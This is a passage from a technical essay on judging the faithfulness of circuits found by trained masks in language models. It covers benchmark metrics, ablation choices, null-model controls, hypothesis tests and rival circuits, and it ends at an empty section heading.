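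| Contributions in the circuit | Logit difference | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, −3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4, −3, 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4, −3, 2, 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

The one-part circuit gets a perfect score only because the three missing contributions cancel each other out. Anyone who tested only a circuit of that size would miss the second-largest contribution in the model.

Mueller and colleagues therefore score the whole curve in MIB's circuit track. They measure the recovered share $f$ for circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and then estimate two areas:

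$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better, including those that outperform the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit's logit difference is from the model's, so 0 is best. CMD is the better choice for explaining a model, including the parts that hurt its performance.

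The areas are less suited to mask studies because large circuits dominate them. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges carry half the weight, while those with 1% or fewer carry only about 1.4%. Random circuits in GPT-2 small get a CMD of 0.75 on IOI, which is what a method would score if it recovered nothing at any size up to 50%. A method that failed completely up to 1% and was perfect from 2% onwards would lose only about 0.014. The CodeLlama-13B circuits, with 0.03% and 0.04% of the edges, are below the smallest size on the scale. The curve itself is therefore worth plotting, with circuit size on a logarithmic axis.

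### Masks and attribution methods on the same benchmark

MIB's trained mask is uniform gradient sampling, the method of Li and Janson. The table gives its CMD alongside attribution methods and two entries from the BlackboxNLP competition, as Arad and colleagues report them:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
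| Replacing each edge alone | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Average of Edge Pruning and three EAP variants | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The mask does about as well as EAP-IG on IOI but clearly worse on multiple choice, even though it chooses edges jointly. In a small model with a planted IOI circuit, the mask also ranked the true edges less accurately than EAP-IG with blended activations (it scored 0.74 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance).

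This seems to conflict with the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, where Edge Pruning did much better than EAP. But that comparison used circuits with 3.4% of the edges and covered the full list of predictions, whereas CMD is based only on the logit difference and mostly measures large circuits. Masks may have their main advantage in small circuits, which barely affect CMD.

Edge Pruning appears only in the two competition entries, both from Mondorf and colleagues, who used EAP-IG scores as starting values for the mask, much as Gu and colleagues used EAP scores. Averaging the resulting mask with scores from three attribution methods gave the best multiple-choice score in the table, so the errors in the mask and the attribution scores may differ. The average also had a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A circuit that matched the model at every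 size would have a CPR of 1, so these circuits outperform the model they came from, and their high CPR doesn't mean that they explain it well.

Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose EAP-IG scores kept changing sign. Combined with a better rule for choosing edges, this matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on IOI, but it raised the CMD on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.14 to 0.45.

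No entry with a trained mask covers a model with more than half a billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues left uniform gradient sampling out of their tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B because it needed too much memory. For those models, the benchmark results support EAP-IG. With blended inputs, its CMD in Llama ranged from about 0 on arithmetic to 0.22 on hard science questions. Methods that score whole components did worse almost everywhere, partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing edges, which would also put a head mask at a disadvantage.

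### A tie at 85% and an eightfold gap at 95%

If we want to compare how complicated two models are, the usual approach is to choose a target share and count the edges needed to reach it. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much the answer depends on the target. He trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same further text. One received ordinary training, and the other also trained on word embeddings altered to make its predictions as wrong as possible. Both still solved over 99% of IOI prompts. He then used EAP-IG to find circuits in each:

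| Recovered share | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, at 80–85% the two tie, and at 95% the ordinary model needs almost half of its 32,491 edges. The area under the curve, however, favours the ordinary model by 0.87 to 0.60.

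Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, so each edge count is an upper limit. The ordinary model reached 95% somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges, and the adversarially trained model needed at most 2,000, so the gap is at least fourfold. The gap also appeared in the other adversarially trained models and with different training text. But these circuits were found with EAP-IG, and a trained mask might reach 95% in the ordinary model with far fewer edges, so the counts depend on both the model and the search method. A claim that a circuit has 1,000 edges should state the performance target, such as 95%, and preferably give the sizes at several targets.

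### Ablation details that change the score

Even with the circuit and its size fixed, the score depends on how we carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace components, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- which token positions to change;
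- whether to remove the original signal or restore it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices. For example, Wang and colleagues replaced heads with averages at particular token positions, while Conmy and colleagues replaced edges with contrast activations at all positions.

Testing a circuit by removing a signal can give a different score from testing it by restoring the signal. Suppose component A feeds B, which is in the circuit, and C, which is not. On the original prompt, B adds 2 to the logit difference and C adds 1. On the contrast prompt, both add 0.

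If we run the original prompt and replace everything outside the circuit, C adds nothing and the circuit recovers 2 of 3, or 67%. If we instead run the contrast prompt and restore A and B to their original values, C, which is outside the circuit, receives the original signal from A and adds 1, so the recovered share is 100%.

Miller and colleagues tested such variations on three published circuits and found that small changes often produced very different scores. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. They don't name one correct method, because what the circuit has to do depends on the ablation. In the example, 67% measures what the circuit does without C's contribution. A study should therefore report all six choices, and scores for two circuits are comparable only if the choices match.

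### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

Even when every candidate gets the same test, the better circuit may not get the better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested this on four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in small models with planted mechanisms. The four tasks were IOI, Greater-Than (the task about years), Python parameters and acronyms.

The study gave every circuit two scores. Faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, negated so that higher is better. Held-out performance was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except that for Greater-Than any valid year counted. The replacement activations for held-out performance always came from other prompts, three for each test prompt. The study compared circuits in pairs of equal size, so neither circuit had the advantage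 of keeping more of the model. It counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness had lower held-out performance.

To rule out the search method as the cause, the study first made candidates by editing published or planted circuits, replacing anywhere from one part to 75% of the parts with others from outside the circuit. When both scores used activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. When the faithfulness test used zeros instead, the rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

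The study then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared circuits from the same method. These are the results for the language-model tasks, with the replacement values used for the faithfulness score:

| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Misranked, means | Misranked, zeros | Average loss, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
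| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Trained edge mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The average loss covers only misranked pairs. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, a loss of one point means a different answer in about three of 300 runs. The study set no minimum gap for counting a pair as misranked, so some of the misrankings behind the 13.2% to 24.4% rates may reflect chance differences between circuits that are about equally good. The Greater-Than result with zeros is far too large to be explained by chance. Changing the score didn't help much either. The logit difference misranked 16.4% of discovered pairs, and a difference in probabilities misranked 17.6%.

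The proposed cause is that ablation changes the inputs of the parts we keep, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replaced inputs rather than because it resembles the mechanism in the intact model. To test this, the study selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and led to a loss of at least half a point. It then restored the real activations of some excluded connections, leaving the circuits unchanged. This reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, on both validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically 17 connections into a single component.

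This is good evidence that the replaced inputs matter, but weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because the search could try up to 50 random sets of connections per pair and needed only one to work. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can reverse any ranking. The restored activations may also carry information that the circuit would have failed to compute, as noted in the study.

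### Testing the study's own yardstick

Held-out performance in this study is itself a faithfulness score. It uses activations from other prompts and counts matching answers instead of measuring KL divergence. A ranking that disagrees with it isn't always wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45:

| | Mary | John | KL divergence | Same answer as the model? |
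|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.007 | No |
| Circuit B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | Yes |

A scores better than B on KL divergence but worse on matching answers. If this happened throughout the test set, the study would call it a misranking, but A is arguably the better account of a model that gives its top answers nearly equal probabilities.

Held-out performance also favours one kind of replacement, because it is measured with activations from other prompts. When scores from zeros disagree with it, the disagreement counts against the zeros. If held-out performance had been measured with zeros, the same disagreement would have counted against the other prompts' activations. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that the two tests rank Greater-Than circuits very differently, but not which ranking is closer to the mechanism.

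There is some independent support for the yardstick. The ten planted circuits score 97% to 100% on it, the hand-made IOI circuit scores 99%, and swapping more of the IOI circuit's parts steadily lowers its score, to 48% after 75% of them. But the published circuit for Python parameters scores only 34%, and trained masks of the same size average 37%. On that task, choosing the "better" circuit means choosing between two that usually disagree with the model. (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found large divergences for this circuit.)

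Someone comparing two candidate masks should score both with at least two replacement values, using both KL divergence and how often the answers match. If the masks' ranking changes with the replacement value or the measure, the scores are not a good reason to discard either mask. Testing a prediction about the unmasked model, such as Gao and colleagues' prediction about very long lists, avoids this problem because it needs no replacement values.

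### CircuitKIT's six checks

Seth and colleagues built several of these tests into CircuitKIT, a software library that runs six checks on a circuit and reports them separately:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Patching | Recovered share with contrast activations outside the circuit |
| Ablation | Recovered share with zeros or means outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits found from different samples of prompts |
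| Robustness | Whether the patching score survives rewording, irrelevant sentences and other contrast prompts |
| Baselines | Performance against random parts, or those with the largest weights, at equal size |
| Generalisation | Performance on a related task, such as IOI spread over two sentences |

The patching and ablation checks often disagree. On IOI, the EAP-IG circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-2 scored almost the same with patching (1.00 and 0.98), but with zero ablation the Gemma-2-2B circuit scored 0.24 and the Phi-2 circuit scored 1.00.

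The disagreement was more serious for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the recovered share was −2.61, and the measure meant to indicate refusal indicated compliance instead. CircuitKIT reports negative shares unchanged, but a score limited to the range from 0 to 1 would have shown this result as 0.

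High scores in these tests mean less than they would for a typical trained mask, because the circuits keep 70% of the components. Two random sets of that size would share about 54% of the components that appear in either, so the stability scores of 80% to 92% are above chance, but by less than they seem. An 80% overlap would be far more impressive for a mask that keeps 1% of the edges.

None of the six checks involves ablating the circuit while keeping the rest of the model, or reporting the prompts where the circuit does worst, so a mask study would have to add both. Most of the checks need only the finished circuit, but checking stability requires finding the circuit again. This takes a minute or two with EAP-IG on a small model, but with a mask it requires repeating the whole training run.

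## Comparing the result with chance

A circuit may do well on held-out prompts because the mask has found the mechanism the model uses, or because training the mask has assembled a new mechanism from parts the model uses for other things. The score can be the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to run the same procedure where there is no mechanism to find and measure how well the resulting circuit does.

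### Masks that make random networks work

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a mask alone can make an untrained image classifier perform better than chance. A network with random weights recognises about 10% of handwritten digits, the same as guessing, and removing weights at random doesn't change this. But when they kept only the weights that would have become large in training, and left them at their random starting values, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. They called such masks supermasks.

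They then froze the random weights and trained the mask by gradient descent. These are accuracies on new images:

| Network | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask chosen by a simple rule | 79.3% | 23.7% |
| Random weights, trained mask | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7% | 75.4% |

The simple rule keeps weights that would have become large in training without changing sign.

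Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a trainable score and used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. In a network with 69 million random weights, they found a subnetwork that classified 73.3% of images correctly. A smaller network with about as many weights as that subnetwork reaches the same accuracy after ordinary training.

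They explain this with a counting argument. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of doing the task well by luck. If there are $S$ subnetworks and we treat them as independent, the probability that none of them does is

$$(1-q)^S$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and $S$ is ten billion, this is about 0.00005. A network with 69 million weights has $2^{69{,}000{,}000}$ subnetworks, so $q$ can be extremely small. Accuracy also rose as the networks became wider, even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, because a wider network has more subnetworks to choose from.

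Those masks covered single weights and kept a large share of them. A circuit mask usually covers heads or edges and keeps a few percent at most, so it has much less freedom. It can still have too much, since the component masks that Conmy and colleagues trained could partly fit networks with reset weights.

### How much a mask can store

Choosing $k$ parts out of $n$ takes $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$ bits, which is the most information a mask of that size can hold:

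| Mask | Bits |
|---|---|
| 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small | 95 |
| 1,100 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small | 6,900 |
| 1,550 of the 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B | 19,700 |

(The last row is a mask that keeps 0.04% of the edges.)

The right answers to 200 prompts with two possible answers each carry 200 bits. If each CodeLlama mask's answers were like coin flips, about $2^{19{,}500}$ of the $2^{19{,}700}$ masks would get all 200 right. By contrast, there are only $2^{95}$ head masks for $2^{200}$ possible lists of answers, so most lists have no head mask that produces them.

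This calculation gives an upper limit, because many masks break the model or give the same answers as one another, and gradient descent can only reach some of the rest. More prompts also make memorising harder. The CodeLlama-13B study trained its mask on 3,840 true-or-false expressions, but their answers still carry only a fifth as many bits as the mask can hold. A mask trained on the model's full list of probabilities also has to match more than one bit per prompt. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a mask has memorised anything, but it does mean a good score on the training prompts is very weak evidence.

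A mask that had only memorised 200 answers would get about half of new ones right. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their IOI masks on more than 36,000 new prompts, so memorisation can't explain their results. But the supermasks' accuracies were also measured on new images, and those masks made a general rule for recognising digits out of a network that had none. Good results on held-out prompts show that a circuit follows a rule that works on similar prompts, but the full model may follow a different one.

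### Five controls

To find out how much of a score comes from the mask, we have to compare it with scores from cases where the mechanism is absent. Random circuits are the simplest comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false positives, recommends the other four comparisons in this table among its controls for interpretability methods in general.

| Control | Question it answers |
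|---|---|
| Random circuits of equal size | Would most circuits of this size do as well? |
| Masks trained on shuffled labels | How well can training fit answers that follow no rule? |
| Same procedure, random weights | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? |
| Same procedure, partly re-initialised model | Which learned parts does it depend on? |
| Same procedure, early training checkpoint | Does it depend on the model having learned this behaviour? |

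*Random circuits* are easy to beat. In *MechRL*, which trains a policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small, random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours the policy had not seen in training. One reason is that random edges rarely connect. If a circuit keeps 3.4% of the edges at random, a given path of three edges survives about once in 25,000 draws.

*Shuffled labels.* For IOI, we can pick one of the two names at random as the "right" answer to each training prompt. If a mask still scores well on those prompts, it can memorise, and training scores mean little. Random answers contain no rule to learn, so the mask should get only half of new prompts right. This control therefore can't show whether masking can create a general rule. To test that, we could train a mask on a consistent wrong rule, such as always answering with the name that comes first. If the mask follows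 this rule on new prompts, masking can produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

*Random weights.* A model with random weights usually makes nearly the same predictions for every prompt, so even an empty circuit would match them well. The mask for this control should therefore be trained to reproduce the correct answers or the trained model's predictions, not the random model's own. For a fair comparison, the trained model needs a mask with the same target.

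One control is to re-initialise only part of the model. Cao and colleagues reset BERT's encoder but kept its word embeddings, and found that the embeddings accounted for most of its tagging score. For a circuit, we could randomise only the layers that supposedly contain the mechanism and train a new mask. If the new mask scores just as well, the original score is poor evidence for a mechanism in those layers. A lower score is harder to interpret, because randomising a layer also changes the input to every later layer.

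An early checkpoint, saved before the model could do the task, is the closest comparison because it has already learned a good deal about words and grammar. If a mask can make such a checkpoint do the task, the mask has at least connected parts that the model had not yet connected. This control is only possible where the developers released early checkpoints, as they did for the Pythia models.

Testing random circuits takes only forward passes, but the other controls require learning new masks. Twenty runs of Edge Pruning would take about 15 hours on one GPU for GPT-2 small and 22,400 GPU-hours for CodeLlama-13B. The study of CodeLlama-13B included none of these controls.

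### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison with random circuits into formal tests. They built each random circuit from random paths between input and output, so that its edges at least connected. They tested two planted circuits and four published ones: IOI, the years task, Python parameters, and induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. (After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next piece is "ley".)

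| Result | Induction | IOI | Years | Python parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Performs as well as the model | No | No | No | No |
| Ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablating it removes all information about the model's scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has no superfluous edges | Yes | No | No | Unclear |

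The sufficiency test compares a circuit with 100 random ones to check whether it is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and years circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most random circuits of that size would still lack part of the mechanism. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, it contains all of a given set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time.

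Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts. All four published circuits failed. The IOI circuit did better than the model on 24% of prompts, and the induction circuit on only 3%.

*Necessity.* Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The circuit for Python parameters failed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and the years task, ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating the whole model. This happened when ablation replaced activations with those from a contrast prompt, but not when it set them to zero. This may be because replacing all activations gives the model a consistent contrast prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations gives it contradictory signals. Shi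 and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

Their stricter test checks whether the ablated model's scores still depend statistically on the full model's scores. A circuit passes if the test finds no dependence. Of the four published circuits, only the induction circuit passed. But the test can miss a real dependence when there are too few prompts. The induction data had just 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often such misses occur.

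To test minimality, they measured how much removing each edge in the circuit changed the score. For comparison, they added a random path to the circuit and measured the change from removing one of its new edges, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. An edge counts as superfluous if removing it doesn't change the score clearly more than removing most of these randomly added edges. Because the test covers many edges, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of edges.

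Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the years circuit had little effect on faithfulness. The main results list the circuit for Python parameters as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

The planted circuits met all the strict criteria, which suggests that the criteria are reasonable. All these tests also work on a trained mask and don't require training another one. A mask should meet the minimality criterion more easily than a hand-made circuit does, since its training already penalises unnecessary edges.

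### Why p = 0.001 can mean little

Suppose we compare a trained mask with 999 random circuits of equal size and none scores as high. If $b$ of $B$ random circuits score at least as high as ours, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}=\frac{1+0}{999+1}=0.001$$

The added 1 counts our own circuit among the draws. If the circuit were just another random draw, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

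But a trained mask is never a random draw, because training searches for a high score. Suppose we draw 100,000 random circuits, keep the best and compare it with 999 new ones. The chance that it beats all 999 is 100,000/100,999, or 99%, so we would almost always report $p=0.001$. Using new prompts wouldn't solve this, because some random circuits really are better than others. Gradient descent searches far more effectively than random drawing does, so we learn very little about a trained mask by showing that it beats random circuits.

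A fairer comparison is to train new masks on each of 20 randomised models, with the same settings, and count how many score as high as the real one. If none does, $p=1/21$, or 0.048. This p-value is larger, but it is better evidence because we optimised the masks in the same way for every model. The size of the gap is also worth reporting. Even then, scoring higher than models with random weights only shows that the model's training made a difference, which few people would doubt if the model can do the task. Scoring higher than early checkpoints is more informative.

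### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond just by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on purpose with a BERT model that has random weights. The model processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis looks for directions in each layer that correlate with whether a review is positive. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, as about 50 of every 1,000 tests will by chance. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove them.

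A small classifier trained on the random model's activations also did better than guessing, because a random network still passes on some information about the words in its input. A correction wouldn't fix this. The paper therefore compares classifiers on the trained BERT with classifiers on 100 randomised copies. For sentiment, every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

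A third experiment used the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the randomised ones. If the trained layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have seemed to add information that was already in the embeddings. These experiments all used classifiers, so they don't show how often trained masks produce false positives.

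The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which all have counterparts in mask studies:

| Failure | Example with a mask |
|---|---|
| Estimation error: results vary with the seed, data or settings, or nobody corrected for multiple tests | Reporting only the best of many training runs |
| Misspecification: even the best allowed explanation fits poorly | Masking neurons when the model uses directions |
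| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Finding two different circuits with the same score |
| Mismatch: the measurement doesn't match the claim | Treating what a circuit can do as what the model does |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models help with much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem. If a model has two pathways that can each produce the answer, a circuit containing either one could outperform every control in this section.

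The paper therefore asks researchers to report, besides a score, which behaviour they want to explain, which explanations they allow, how they measure error and how much error remains. They should also report how the result varies with seeds and data, and which null models they tried. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. They should also say whether their claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. For a mask, "these 1,041 edges are enough to produce the answer with contrast activations" is a much narrower claim than "the model computes the answer with these 1,041 edges".

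According to the paper, these practices need not take much compute, because several null models take no more than one forward pass and 20 draws are enough to get below $p=0.05$. This is true for classifiers on stored activations, but a trained mask needs another full training run for each draw.

The paper calls its framework tentative and excludes exploratory work, studies of what people understand from an explanation, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. Researchers must disclose which behaviour, set of allowed explanations and error measure they chose, but they can still choose ones that favour the result they want.

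## Repeating the search and looking for rival circuits

Comparing a circuit with null models can reveal that mask training assembled it from unrelated parts, but it gives no basis for choosing between two circuits that both outperform the null models. To find out whether a circuit has a rival, we have to repeat the search and deliberately look for a different circuit.

### The smallest case

Suppose a network outputs 1 if component A or component B is 1, and both components copy the input. The input is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. If we keep A and give B its activation from the contrast prompt, the output is still 1, so {A} is a faithful circuit. It is also minimal, because removing A would leave an empty circuit. The same is true of {B}. A mask trained with a penalty for each component it keeps will keep only one of them, and which one may depend on the random seed.

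A mask that returns {A} fits at least three different networks. We can separate them by intervening on the whole model:

| What B does | Output after ablating A | Output after ablating both | Output on the contrast prompt with B's original activation inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the input, like A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the input only when A is missing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

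Ablating A alone reveals a second pathway. The last column shows whether that pathway was already active or only a backup, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Listing every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks so small that they could test every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations of which logic gates ("and", "or" and so on) its neurons could be computing.

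They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that responded to swaps as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of combinations of circuit and interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number, but only up to four tasks.

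These counts overstate the number of separate mechanisms because a perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal. Two circuits that differ only by one idle connection count as two. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

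They point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the model. This does not hold when the goal is to remove a behaviour from the A-or-B network. Someone who knows only about {A} will ablate A and find that the behaviour is still there.

### Penalising overlap with earlier circuits

In a language model we can't list every circuit, but we can make the search avoid the ones it has already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, do this by adding a term to the loss of DiscoGP, which they use to mask edges only, with zeros as replacement values:

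$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(\ell_e)$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(\ell_e)$ is the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$. The new mask can still reuse an old edge, but doing so adds an extra penalty.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found these two circuits:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
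|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Second | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either, which is how this section measures overlap. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges (1.9%). On other tasks, which covered grammar and Python parameters, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

Without the penalty, two IOI runs with different seeds overlapped by 18.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that people may mistake this overlap for evidence that the method is stable. So ordinary reruns can miss rival circuits that a deliberate search finds.

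The two IOI circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. Each includes about 70% of the components, and their components overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They conclude that the runs don't converge on a common core. However, the number of shared edges would shrink as runs are added even if a common core existed. An edge with a 90% chance of being kept in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 runs used 6,560 different edges, while random circuits of the same size would have used about 15,000. The search therefore does favour some edges, and counting how often each edge appears would show this better than counting the edges shared by all runs.

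### Did the search build the rivals?

A mask can make even a random network perform a task, so the second circuit may be a product of mask training rather than a pathway the model uses. Setting the removed components to zero makes this more likely, because it puts the remaining components in a state that does not normally occur.

If the model can use either circuit, as in the A-or-B case, it should still do the task after we ablate one of them. Ablating the first IOI circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So the second circuit apparently can't do the task with most of the model intact, even though it can do it alone. This isn't conclusive, because the ablation also removes the 96 edges the circuits share, which the second circuit may need. A fairer test would keep those edges and ablate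 the rest of the first circuit.

Chen and colleagues hold that the rivals are active in normal operation and aren't just backups. Their best evidence against the objection comes from other methods, some of which used contrast activations instead of zeros. They reran ACDC on IOI and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. They also ran Edge Pruning with different seeds and two different targets:

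| Method and setting | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, contrast activations | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the full predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 |

Circuits still differ between runs with contrast activations, so zeros can't be the whole cause, but zeros seem to make the problem much worse. With ACDC, the edges found in every run make up about half of an average circuit with contrast activations and only 14% with zeros.

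The overlap between circuits also depends on the training target. The least similar pair of Edge Pruning circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the target was the right answer and by 34.0% when it was the model's full list of predictions. Chen and colleagues consider the extra stability only apparent, because the mask has to keep edges that affect words irrelevant to the task. But for someone who wants to explain the model's actual predictions, this is a good reason to train on the full list, using KL divergence, because far fewer circuits can reproduce everything the model predicts than can put "Mary" above "John".

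### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected circuits from different runs, then searched within the result and found a circuit with only three edges that solves 86.7% of IOI prompts. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

That head is one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the names they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it gives every position the same weight. The repeated name appears twice in the prompt and the other name once, so the head probably lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, which leaves the right name ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that lowers the right answer's score in the full model. This would be a clear example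 of a search finding something the model can do but doesn't normally do.

Chen and colleagues use the three edges to argue that no edge is indispensable. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one of the three from the full model, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. This is puzzling because the edges form a single path, so removing one already cuts it. The damage from removing a second edge must come from some other interaction.

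Removing all three edges from the IOI circuits already found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. The researchers then banned the three edges from the search. It no longer found any circuit with an accuracy above 80% on mixed IOI prompts, but it did when all the prompts had the same order of names. This makes the task easier because in prompts ordered like "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed by using position alone. The banned edges may therefore be unnecessary only for this simpler rule.

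### What a proof adds

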